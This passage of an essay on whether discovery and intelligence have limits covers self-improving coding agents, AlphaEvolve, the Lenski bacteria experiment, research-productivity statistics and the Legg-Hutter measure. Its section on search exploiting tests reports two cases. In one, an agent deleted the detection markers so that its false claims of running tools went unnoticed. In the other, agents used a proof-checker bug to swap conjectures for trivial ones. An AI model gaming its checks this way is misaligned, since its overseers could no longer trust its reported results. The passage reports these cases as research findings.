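2. The parent studies logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code, which creates a new agent.
3. The system tests the new agent on 10 coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
4. If the new agent can still edit code, it goes into the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

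After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes included more precise file editing and a routine that tried several solutions and picked the best.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the system without each of two main features. When the original agent made all the changes, the gains soon tapered off. When there was no archive and every new agent had to build on the latest one, a bad change made later improvement harder. In the full system, two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored lower than their own parents. A search that kept only improvements would have discarded them, which is good evidence that stepping stones matter here too.

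The improvements carried over to another language model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet replacing the model used in the search, the original agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. But some of the measured gain on Polyglot came from choosing agents that happened to do well on the 50 tasks used in the search. The best agent solved 38.0% of those tasks, compared with 30.7% of the full set.

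These results don't show that the process would continue. Eighty rounds is a short run, a score can't rise above 100%, and the useful changes were mostly ones a human engineer would recognize. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would bring further gains, and they expect the fixed language model to limit what the code around it can achieve.

Later systems removed some of these restrictions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how well its descendants do. This gives credit to a stepping stone, but only after the system has explored where it leads. The Darwin Gödel Machine had fixed rules for choosing parents, whereas a system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to improve itself. The ability to change every part of itself doesn't guarantee that a system is open-ended, although *Hyper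 Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls such systems "fully open-ended". Tierra's creatures could change all of their own code and still reached a plateau.

### AlphaEvolve and the plateaus of 2026

AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses similar methods on scientific and engineering problems. A person supplies a starting program and another program that scores solutions. Language models then propose changes, and a database keeps good and varied versions for later rounds. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method had needed since 1969. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result for about three-quarters and beat it for about a fifth.

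On any one of these problems, the gains must eventually stop or become tiny. The number of multiplications, for example, can't fall below some minimum, even if no one knows what it is. AlphaEvolve goes on making discoveries only because people keep giving it new problems and new ways to score the solutions.

Some newer systems try to extend the search when it stalls. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) tested one such system on machine-learning research, antibody design and the design of small molecules. In all three, results improved quickly and then leveled off. The system detected this and expanded or revised its search space, for instance by introducing a new family of antibody sequences. Improvement resumed after each revision. With this step switched off, the search stopped at a worse result. Enhanced POET also kept going for longer after its designers gave it a richer space of obstacle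 courses, but the newer system changes its search space itself. Its results are some of the best evidence that improvement can resume after a plateau, though they can't show that there will always be another useful revision.

*ExpEvolve* (2026) describes a system with an explicit rule for recognizing a plateau. If the best score varies by no more than one part in 10,000 over several generations, the system changes how it chooses its next moves. It restores the old settings as soon as the score improves and repeats the procedure at the next plateau, so the designers evidently expected the search to stall more than once.

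Making the candidates more varied may not be enough. *An important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers* (2026) reports that searches tend to settle on one principle and then refine it. A search for a better delivery schedule, for example, might produce hundreds of versions of the same method and no alternatives. Common remedies are to make the model's choices more random, use several models or bring in material from outside. In the paper's tests, such methods could make the candidates more diverse, but they didn't change which principle dominated the solutions the search kept.

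### Do language models repeat themselves?

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) found early evidence that a language model can produce ideas that look original but soon run out of different ones. They had a model write 4,000 research ideas on each of several topics. After they removed near-duplicates, only about 200 per topic, or 5%, remained. Experts still rated the best of these as more novel than ideas by human researchers. In a follow-up study, researchers carried out ideas from both groups, and the ratings of the model's ideas fell further than those of the human ideas.

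Using several models may not help much if they have similar tendencies. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues found that different language models often give strikingly similar answers to questions with many possible answers.

Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, studied repetition over much longer sequences. They asked a model to change a short program that steers an agent around a grid, then to change the result, and so on for 300 steps. They accepted every valid program, however good or bad, so that any repetition had to come from the model and not from selection. They counted the different programs and the different program structures, ignoring details such as whether an agent turns left or right when comparing structures. For comparison, they used an older method that replaces a random part of the program with a randomly generated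 one.

The table shows averages for random replacement and for four of the instructions given to Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model.

| Method or instruction | Different programs | Different structures |
|---|---|---|
| Random replacement, no language model | 270 | 143 |
| Include "exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
| Make "minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
| Produce a program that is "slightly restructured" | 44 | 16 |
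| Apply "a small mutation" | 52 | 1.7 |

The last three instructions asked for small changes, but that alone doesn't explain the repetition, because many small changes can add up to a large one. Here they mostly led back to earlier programs, and some runs ended up alternating between two versions. Most of the 50 instructions tested led to heavy repetition, and instructions with similar meanings could have very different effects. In 87% of the runs, the model produced fewer than 20 structures in 300 steps.

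The choice of model also made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs, all with the same structure. GPT-5 Mini, when set to reason through a problem before answering, produced up to 301 different programs, counting the starting one, and 225 structures, more structural variety than random replacement achieved. The two models tested both with and without reasoning produced more varied programs with it, but Gurkan and colleagues ran each model only once per instruction.

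The experiment shows a bias in how some models change programs, but it probably exaggerates the problem for complete discovery systems. Each request contained only the current program, so the model couldn't detect when it was returning to an old one. The Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve keep archives, and their tests can favor programs that move away from familiar forms. Gurkan and colleagues leave open how well selection counteracts the bias. They also didn't measure what the programs did, so most of the 143 structures produced by random replacement may have been useless.

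Similar loops appear outside programming. Gurkan and colleagues cite a study by Arend Hintze and others in which one model turned a text into an image, another described the image, and the description went back to the first model as its next text. Across 700 runs, the images converged on 12 visual motifs. Making the models' choices more random didn't prevent this.

### Can AI researchers keep up with human ones?

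Research requires a longer chain of decisions than changing a short program. In 2024 Sakana AI introduced The AI Scientist, a system that proposes a hypothesis, writes and runs an experiment, and writes a paper about the results. Air Street Press notes that a fully AI-generated paper has since passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference.

Raileanu argued in her 2026 talk that such agents still fall behind human experts over long periods. When both work on the same open problems, the agents improve quickly at first and then stall, while the experts keep improving. The agents are good at combining known methods but weak at exploring unfamiliar ones.

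More recent results suggest that at least part of this gap is closing. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 476*, describes TasteVal, a benchmark that tests how well models design a series of AI experiments and interpret the results. By its measure, the ability of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, beat the baseline set by 24 human experts at roughly a thirtieth of the cost per attempt.

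At that rate, results from agents even a year old are a poor guide to how good today's agents are. But TasteVal gives the model a fixed research problem, so it doesn't test whether a model can find a problem worth working on, which Raileanu considers the source of most breakthroughs. It also doesn't show whether a model that leads after eight tasks would still be finding new approaches after a year on one subject.

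Raileanu's team built DiscoBench, which can generate more than 400 million AI research tasks, hoping that practice on many kinds of problem will make agents better at discovery in general. Early results show that more training tasks, and more varied ones, help agents with problems they haven't seen. This is encouraging, but having many tasks doesn't guarantee that progress will continue. AdA's progress slowed even though it also had a vast number of tasks.

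### When the search exploits the test

All of these systems depend on a test, and a search can find ways to pass it without doing what the designers wanted. *The Darwin Gödel Machine: AI that improves itself by rewriting its own code* (Sakana AI, 2025) gives an example. Agents sometimes falsely claimed to have run tools, so the researchers had the system try to reduce this. They detected the false claims using special markers in the agents' logs. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, although its instructions forbade this. The false claims were still there, but the test could no longer detect them. The researchers could trace this because the archive recorded every change.

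Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, expect this problem to get worse as systems become more capable, because a powerful search also tries behavior that a test's designers didn't anticipate. They cite a simulated mathematics conference in which a group of agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a conjecture with a trivial one. Other agents learned the trick and used it on unsolved problems. But some agents reported the cheating, tried to alert the organizers and eventually staged a boycott.

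A system that kept finding new ways to cheat could satisfy the novelty and learnability conditions without producing anything of value, since each new trick can surprise an observer and earlier tricks may help the observer understand later ones. Genewein and colleagues suggest broader goals that are harder to fake, such as general scientific progress. But feedback on such goals is rare and slow, so a search can't rely on it at every step.

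### Sutton's argument against imitation

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, thinks generative AI is missing an essential part of discovery. In *AI Creativity and Discovery*, a talk from June 2026, he retells a joke about a reviewer who finds a piece of work both novel and good, except that the good parts aren't novel and the novel parts aren't good. Sutton applies this to models that learn by imitating examples. In his view, their good output comes from following the examples and their novel output comes from choosing at random, so no output is both good and novel.

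By his account, discovery requires producing variations, evaluating them, and keeping the best, as both evolution and science do. A model trained only to imitate can produce variations but has no way to evaluate them when it runs, so a good new idea "flickers away and is lost". The variations also have to be partly blind, because if the answer were already known, there would be nothing to discover.

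This argument doesn't apply to the Darwin Gödel Machine or AlphaEvolve, because both carry out all three steps. Sutton accepts that some language models now do more than imitate, and he counts the coding agent Claude Code among the systems that have found things both novel and good. Genewein and colleagues describe reinforcement learning and extra computation at run time as standard practice for today's leading models. Sutton's criticism therefore applies to a kind of model that the leading developers have already moved beyond.

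Even for pure imitation, "never both" is too strong. AlphaFold, another of Sutton's examples of real discovery, learned to predict the shapes of proteins mainly from shapes scientists had already measured. It then accurately predicted shapes that nobody knew. A pattern learned from examples can evidently give a result that is both new and right. Sutton could answer that AlphaFold's designers did the evaluating when they tried different versions and kept the best. That would explain how they discovered a good method, but the method's predictions would still be new.

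His account of where evaluation should come from matters more for open-endedness. He thinks a fully autonomous system needs an explicit goal, but Stanley and Lehman's work suggests that such a goal can mislead an ambitious search. Picbreeder's human visitors evaluated pictures without a fixed goal. An autonomous system doing the same would need its own way to judge what is interesting, and OMNI is an attempt to get that judgment from a language model.

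### The abstraction barrier

Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, suspects that language models are limited by the concepts they can form. Today's models inherit concepts such as force from human writing and can combine them in new ways, but he hypothesizes an "abstraction barrier" that keeps them from forming new basic concepts from raw data. He argues that computation can't produce such concepts without an agent that has experiences and can connect symbols to the physical world.

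Genewein and colleagues illustrate the idea with a hypothetical model trained on as much text as a modern one, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that this model could reason its way to general relativity or quantum mechanics without the concepts of calculus, gravitation and electromagnetism. If they are right, recent successes may show that AI is quickly mastering the concepts people already have, without showing that it will go beyond them as quickly.

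They treat the barrier as an open question and give reasons why it might not stop progress. Large groups of AI systems might achieve far more than people even if no single system could form concepts better than a person can. Developers might also overcome the barrier by training systems through interaction with the world. But new physical concepts would then need experiments. Faster computers don't speed up chemical reactions or living things, so discovery might continue at the pace of experimental science instead of computing.

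The thought experiment is less convincing because it deprives the model of evidence as well as concepts. Quantum mechanics grew out of measurements of light and heat that nobody had made in Newton's time, so a human genius confined to a library of that period would have failed too. Calculus would be a fairer test, since its inventors depended much less on new measurements. A model that invented calculus after training only on earlier texts would be strong evidence against the barrier. But far too little writing from before Newton survives to train a model as large as today's.

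*Mathematics for and by human cognition* (2026) describes a small experiment in which Zeng and colleagues tested whether GPT-2, a language model from 2019, could come up with the concept of zero. It couldn't, but it quickly learned the concept from a few examples. This shows that a model can use a concept it couldn't invent. The result is weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable than GPT-2. People also did arithmetic for many centuries before they treated zero as a number.

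AI's mathematical results of 2026 don't settle the matter either. Most of them answer questions that people had already asked, in terms that people had already defined. But a proof can introduce new concepts on the way to answering an old question, so the proofs may contain evidence against the barrier. Finding such evidence in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis would mean searching 17 million lines of code for an idea that helps to prove something else.

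## Are evolution and human science running out of discoveries?

Biological evolution and human science have lasted far longer than any artificial system, and both have left records that researchers can check for a slowdown. Most of these records suggest that progress continues but each further step takes more time or effort.

### Bacteria in twelve flasks

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski put bacteria from one strain of *Escherichia coli* into twelve flasks with a little glucose, which they use up within a day. Every day since then, researchers have moved 1% of each population to a fresh flask, where it grows a hundredfold again. That takes between six and seven doublings a day, or about 2,400 generations a year. The conditions never change, so the bacteria can improve only through mutation and natural selection. Every 500 generations the researchers also freeze samples, which they can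 later revive to compete against their descendants.

To measure fitness, the researchers grow evolved bacteria and the ancestral strain together for a day and compare how many times each doubles. If the ancestors double six times and the evolved bacteria double nine times, the evolved bacteria have a fitness of 1.5.

Fitness rose quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Such a curve may be approaching a ceiling, or it may keep rising forever. In *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations* (2013), Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski compared two formulas for fitness w after t generations, each with two adjustable numbers:

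- Hyperbola: w = 1 + at/(t + b). The fraction t/(t + b) gets ever closer to 1 but never reaches it, so fitness stays below 1 + a.
- Power law: w = (bt + 1)^a. This has no ceiling, but it rises very slowly if a is small.

For the first 50,000 generations, the best fits were w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4,431) and w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095. They give these values:

| Generation | Hyperbola | Power law |
|---|---|---|
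| 10,000 | 1.486 | 1.457 |
| 40,000 | 1.631 | 1.660 |
| 50,000 | 1.644 | 1.695 |
| 60,000 | 1.653 | 1.725 |
| 1 million | 1.698 | 2.252 |

The power law fitted the data better. Lenski writes in *What is adaptation by natural selection?* that a power law fitted to only the early data also predicted later fitness accurately. Hyperbolas fitted to early data did worse, and the bacteria later exceeded the fitness limits that those curves implied.

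Lenski's team then tested the predictions for generation 60,000 in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the hyperbola predicts that fitness will rise by only 1.3%, while the power law predicts 3.9%. To detect such small differences, the team had the bacteria compete against a strain from generation 40,000 instead of the ancestor. The competitors were so evenly matched that each contest could run for three days. After more than 1,100 contests, the power law again fitted better.

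Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, checked whether the long rise in fitness in Lenski's data depends on how researchers measure fitness. The usual measure compares growth per doubling of the ancestor, but one can also compare growth per day. In a simulation, fitness per day leveled off early while fitness per doubling kept rising, so the choice of measure can affect the result. Lenski's data showed the same long-term trend on both measures, which means the rise was not an artifact of the usual one. However, the two measures ranked the twelve populations differently at almost every point.

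The experiment's website, The LTEE, concludes that fitness can increase "forever", or at least for a very long time. The data support only the weaker claim. They count against a ceiling of 1.7 times the ancestor's fitness, but a curve with a ceiling of 5 times might fit them as well as the power law does. Under the fitted power law, the bacteria would need about 6.5 trillion generations, or 2.7 billion years, to become ten times as fit as their ancestor. The power law must also fail at some point, because no cell can copy itself instantly.

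The shape of the curve doesn't reveal much about its cause either. Lenski attributes the slowdown to helpful mutations helping less in bacteria that are already fit, and to competition between lineages with different helpful mutations. But according to *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014), a slowing rise in fitness is barely enough to tell rival explanations apart, including some in which mutations don't affect one another's benefits. Researchers can also test the explanations against the number of mutations that accumulated.

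A more basic objection is that bacteria that grow faster in an unchanging flask aren't a new kind of organism. They resemble a robot that travels slightly faster on every attempt, which Sigaud and colleagues gave as an example of dull novelty. There has been at least one bigger change: after about 31,000 generations, one of the twelve populations evolved the ability to eat the citrate in its flask, which *E. coli* normally can't do when oxygen is present. When Blount, Borland and Lenski restarted evolution from frozen samples, those from later generations were more likely to evolve the ability again, so earlier mutations had evidently been stepping stones. Still, one such change in twelve populations over so many generations is weak evidence that such changes will keep coming without end.

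### Families of fossils

The fossil record contains new kinds of organism, and the activity statistics of Bedau and colleagues, which count how long components persist, put it in the class of unbounded evolution. In *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems*, Bedau, Snyder and colleagues (1997) analyzed two catalogs, one of all kinds of organism and one of 3,358 families of marine animals. They added up the ages of all families alive at a given time. Despite several mass extinctions, both this total and the number of families have grown faster than linearly since the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago. The average age stopped rising in the Permian, over 250 million years ago, and since then the total has grown because there are more families, not because families last longer.

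These numbers are weaker evidence of adaptation than the numbers from simulations, because Bedau and colleagues (1998) had no fossil record without natural selection to compare with the real one. They assumed that any family that left fossils was well adapted, so they counted every new family as a useful innovation.

Life on Earth may also have had too little time to reach its limit. In Bugs, one of the simulations in the 1997 study, agents fed on blocks of nine squares. A strategy that visited more squares could support more agents, but no strategy could visit more than nine. The agents made at least three major improvements in the first fifth of the run and then only drifted between equally good strategies. Bedau and colleagues point out that the curve for fossils looks like the beginning of the curve for Bugs. They suspect that life has avoided such a limit because new organisms keep creating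 new ways to live. That may explain the growth so far, but we can't tell from a count of families whether it will continue.

They also thought that evolution might be bounded for bacteria in a chemostat, a vessel with a steady supply of food. Lenski's flasks work differently but are just as confined, so evolution could be bounded there even if it is open-ended on a planet.

### More researchers for the same growth

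For human research, economists can measure the effort as well as the results. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, used this definition:

research productivity = growth rate of a technology / effective number of researchers

The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could pay for. Research productivity would be constant if a fixed number of researchers could keep a technology growing at a constant percentage rate.

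Their best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The pace hardly changed for nearly half a century, but each doubling came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity therefore fell to less than an eighteenth of its earlier level. They found declines elsewhere too:

| Area | Average yearly fall in research productivity |
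|---|---|
| Computer chips | 6.8% |
| Seed yields (corn, soybeans, cotton, wheat) | About 5% |
| Survival from cancer and heart disease | About 5% |
| US companies | About 10% |
| US economy since the 1930s | 5.1% |

For the US economy, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures growth in total factor productivity, the part of output that more labor and capital don't explain. Research effort rose by a factor of 23 between the 1930s and the 2000s while growth slowed by a factor of less than 2, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41. The 2020 version, which EdCentral quotes, concludes that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing steadily.

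Research productivity has also fallen across the economy as a whole. A decline in every industry would not by itself prove this, because each technology could get harder to improve while people kept overall productivity constant by replacing old technologies with new ones, as electricity replaced steam.

Another objection is harder to answer, because the result depends on measuring progress in percentages. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* notes that about 25 doublings have made chips over 30 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, and says it is odd to be surprised that the next doubling takes more people. If 18 times as many researchers now add over 30 million times as many transistors, each researcher adds almost two million times as many as one did then.

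Suppose a fixed team improves a machine by one unit every year. That is 10% growth when the machine's performance is 10 units, but only 1% when it is 100. Research productivity by this definition has fallen tenfold, although the team is as inventive as ever. Bloom and colleagues accept that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title for their paper. They have strong evidence that steady percentage growth takes more and more effort, but it doesn't show that researchers are making fewer discoveries.

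### Are papers and patents less disruptive?

Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, tried to measure discoveries more directly. They analyzed 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million US patents from 1976 to 2010. A disruptive paper, in their sense, makes earlier work less relevant, so later authors cite it without citing the papers it built on. The CD index measures this from the citations of the following five years:

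CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. If F = 6, B = 2 and R = 2, the score is (6 − 2)/(6 + 2 + 2), or 0.4. Scores range from −1 to 1. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62, because it replaced earlier models. A Nobel-winning 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham scores −0.22, because it built on a theorem that physicists still cite.

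Between 1945 and 2010, the average disruptiveness score fell from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences and from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences. But the number of highly disruptive papers stayed almost constant while the total number of papers grew enormously, so the decline in the average doesn't mean that breakthroughs have stopped.

Critics doubt that scores from different decades can be compared. *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023) points out that reference lists have become much longer. When a paper has more references, later papers are more likely to cite at least one of them, which increases R. If R rises from 2 to 32 in the example above, the score drops from 0.4 to 0.1, although the paper is no less original. In a simulation in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024), the decline reversed when reference lists stopped growing.

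Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found a different problem with papers that have no references listed in the database. B and R are zero for these papers, so a single citation gives them the maximum score of 1. A bug in plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers with this score from a chart in the 2023 study. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank for patents. They also checked 100 of the papers listed without references and found that 93 did have them.

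The original team replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) that those 100 papers came from another database, which had three times as many entries without references as their own. That other database included editorials, obituaries and 456 "For Dummies" guides. More importantly, they repeated the analysis with Holst and colleagues' own correction for missing references and still found a drop in disruptiveness of 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. They compare this drop to the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one.

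Some decline therefore seems to remain, but it is much smaller than the fall in the raw averages, which was 0.36 in the physical sciences and 0.48 in the social sciences. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which found a decline. The original team helped compile the list, and many of the studies share databases, so they aren't 105 independent confirmations. The most useful ones don't rely on citations, such as studies of patent texts, 4,114 car models and 11,000 Japanese woodblock prints.

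Park and colleagues doubt that scientists have simply run out of easy discoveries, because different fields would be unlikely to run out at the same time. That is a fair point, but changes in publishing that affected every field could also cause a similar decline in each.

### Has AI changed the trend?

It is too early to say from these measures. The CD index needs five years of citations, so nobody can score a paper from 2026 until 2031. Bloom and colleagues' data end before large language models existed.

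*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) finds that research still follows established trends. But its evidence comes from how papers are written, such as their vocabulary and density of technical terms, and the writing could stay the same even if the discoveries changed. Such measures could easily miss a large change in output like the mathematical results of autumn 2026.

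The evidence on AI's effect on variety is mixed. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which ideas from AI improved people's individual creative work but made the works more alike. It also cites research linking earlier uses of AI to greater scientific novelty, especially when AI helped combine existing knowledge. Findings about AI research itself are also mixed. Wu and colleagues describe one study that found AI papers became more disruptive after 2014 and another that found AI patents became less disruptive over the two decades to 2020.

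AI could also make discoveries cheaper even if they keep getting harder. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task falls at least fourfold each year, so it halves at least every six months. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the research effort needed for steady growth doubles only every 13 years. If AI could do all the work of research, its falling cost would easily offset the growing difficulty for as long as both trends lasted. But much research also needs laboratories, materials and patients, which don't get cheaper nearly as fast.

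### Horgan and Rescher

The science journalist John Horgan argued in *The End of Science* (1996) that the greatest discoveries may already have been made. The theory of evolution, the structure of DNA, quantum mechanics and the big bang are broadly right, he wrote, so scientists can't discover them again and are unlikely to replace them. He thought that mostly details and applications remained, along with untestable speculation, such as string theory, which he called "ironic science".

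Two years later, astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. This was a major surprise, but Horgan could answer that it changed the big bang theory without overturning it. His claim is hard to test because almost any discovery can count as a detail of some broader theory.

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher took the opposite view in *Scientific Progress* (1978). He built on Immanuel Kant's remark that every answer drawn from experience raises a new question. Before anyone knew that atoms have nuclei, for example, nobody could ask what holds a nucleus together. Scientists have no fixed list of questions to work through, because their answers keep raising new ones.

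Rescher thought that discoveries of the same importance would cost more and more, because researchers exhaust what they can find with existing instruments and then need more powerful and expensive ones. If society stopped increasing its spending, such discoveries would come more slowly but would not stop.

Horgan and Rescher can both accept that small questions will never run out. They disagree about whether important ones will. Kant's principle that every answer raises new questions doesn't settle this, because the questions could continue forever even if each mattered only half as much as the last.

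### What rising costs can show

Both Horgan and Rescher can explain why discoveries take more and more effort. Suppose there are only 1,000 discoveries to make, and researchers search at random. Once they have made half of them, half of their finds are repeats, so the next new discovery takes twice as much effort as the first. Suppose instead that the supply is endless but each discovery takes 0.1% more effort than the one before. The table gives the effort needed for the next discovery in both cases, as a multiple of the effort needed for the first.

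| Discoveries already made | Only 1,000 exist | Endless supply |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 200 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| 500 | 2.00 | 1.65 |
| 900 | 10 | 2.46 |
| 990 | 100 | 2.69 |

With real data, the first two rows would be indistinguishable until near the end of the finite supply, when the effort needed for each discovery rises sharply. The US figures don't show such a sharp rise. According to Bloom and colleagues, research productivity fell by a factor of 8 between the 1960s and the 2000s, but by a factor of only 1.7 between the 1980s and the 2000s. This is mild evidence against discoveries running out soon, though economic growth is a very indirect measure of discovery.

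Discoveries can also take more effort for reasons other than a shortage of easy ones. Bloom and colleagues cite work by the economist Benjamin Jones, who found that inventors were getting their first patents at a later age and working in larger teams. He argued that they have more to learn before they can contribute anything new. If that is the main cause, AI systems that already know the literature should noticeably reduce the effort each discovery takes, but they should help less if the easy discoveries are gone.

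Repeated discoveries would be more direct evidence. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Similarly, if two research teams each make 100 discoveries and 50 are the same, there are probably about 200 within their reach. If only two are the same, there are probably about 5,000. The method assumes that the teams search independently, but real scientists read the same journals and follow the same fashions, so their discoveries would overlap even if the supply were huge. It also estimates only what the teams can reach with their present ideas and instruments.

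In Wu and colleagues' inventory, the exceptions to the decline are often young or fast-changing fields, such as fetal surgery. If opening a new field makes discoveries easier again, and opening fields doesn't itself get harder, research can continue even though every individual field runs out of discoveries. Nobody has yet measured the effort needed to open a field well enough to tell whether research can continue this way.

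## If discovery has no end, does intelligence have a limit?

Whether there is always more to discover is separate from how good a person or machine can become at discovering it. Noughts and crosses can be learned completely, but no fixed program can prove every mathematical truth. Asking whether intelligence has a limit requires a measure of ability that doesn't depend on one game or subject.

### The Legg-Hutter score

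The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed such a measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = the sum, over every environment μ in E, of 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, which can be anything that chooses its next action on the basis of what has happened so far.
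- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. The rewards set the goal, so each environment is also a task.
- E is the set of all computable environments in which the rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of its shortest description as a program. Each extra bit halves the task's weight, 2^−K(μ).
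- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

Suppose there were only three tasks, with descriptions of 5, 8 and 20 bits. A specialist earns 1 on the longest and 0.1 on the other two, while a generalist earns 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 respectively. The specialist scores about 0.0035 and the generalist about 0.027, nearly eight times as much. Legg and Hutter intended this result. They point out that the chess champion Garry Kasparov would still play formidably if someone changed the rules of chess, whereas the chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reprogrammed it.

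Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. It begins by treating every computable environment as possible and simpler ones as more likely. After each observation, it lowers the probability of the environments that fit the observation poorly. It then considers every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

Even AIXI is limited by chance. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two coins will land heads, and wins the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one, which wins half the time, and AIXI can't do better. If the coins were heavily biased towards heads, AIXI would learn this and start guessing two.

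No computer can run AIXI, because no program can work out K for every environment. But programs can come as close to its score as you like. A program could contain a finite table of AIXI's choices after every possible history of up to 100 steps. It would lose at most the reward that AIXI would have earned after step 100, and a program with a longer table would lose less. AIXI's score is therefore an upper limit that programs can approach but never reach, like 1 for the series 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on.

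Such tables are useless in practice because nobody can compute their entries, and with four possible observations at each step, a table for 100 steps would need about 10^60 entries. Genewein and colleagues describe algorithms that are guaranteed to get closer to AIXI with more computing power, but the simplest of these need rapidly growing amounts of it for each further gain of the same size.

The maximum is also a poor guide to how useful further intelligence would be. The weights of all tasks add up to no more than 1, so later gains in the score must be small, but they can reflect large gains in ability. For example, an agent might master all of chemistry and raise its score by less than a billionth.

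### No program can learn to predict everything

An agent has to predict the results of its actions, so limits on prediction are also limits on intelligence. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that no program can learn to predict every computable sequence, even with unlimited time, memory and data. The predictors in the proof read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next symbol. A predictor has learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes for good.

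You can defeat a predictor by writing a second program that runs it and always outputs the opposite of its guess. The table shows the result for three simple predictors, all of which guess 0 when they have no basis for a prediction.

| Predictor's rule | Sequence on which it is always wrong |
|---|---|
| Always guess 0 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 ... |
| Repeat the last symbol | 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 ... |
| Repeat the symbol before last | 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 ... |

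Each of these sequences is easy for some other predictor, but that predictor also has a sequence on which it always fails. Randomizing the guesses doesn't help, because the second program can output whichever symbol the predictor is less likely to guess, and the predictor then does no better than a coin toss.

The second program consists of the predictor and a short instruction to reverse its guesses, so it is only slightly longer than the predictor. Every simple predictor therefore fails on some simple sequence. A predictor that can learn all sequences of complexity up to n bits must have a complexity of about n bits itself, and Legg also showed that little more than n bits is enough. Simple predictors can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, the rule "always guess 0" learns any sequence that starts with a million coin tosses and then continues with only zeros.

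Legg's paper describes a second limit, similar to Gödel's theorem. For any level of complexity, there are predictors that learn all sequences up to that level. But in any consistent set of axioms, once the level is high enough, no one can prove that a particular predictor does this. Legg puts the threshold at around 1,000 bits, about as much information as a 125-character sentence. Developers would have to look for more general predictors by experiment, and could never prove they had found one.

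These results matter less in practice than they seem to, because the sequences that require a complex predictor are extremely hard to produce. If some program can always output the nth symbol in fewer than 2^n steps, one short predictor, which tries all short programs, will eventually learn the sequence. But this predictor is too slow to be practical. Legg notes that the theorem also holds for measures of complexity that include computing time, so a fast predictor fails on some sequence that can be produced about as quickly as the predictor runs.

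No program is therefore the most general, since for each one there is another that can learn more. But a program of fixed size can only ever learn a limited range of patterns. More data from the same sequence won't raise this limit, because the proof already allows unlimited data. The program needs information from somewhere else, such as an engineer who improves it.

### Objections to averaging over all tasks

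The Legg-Hutter score depends on which programming language, or "reference machine", you use to measure the length of a description. Switching machines changes each complexity K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between them. This rarely matters for an object whose complexity is a million bits, but a difference of 20 bits can change a task's weight in the score by a factor of about a million.

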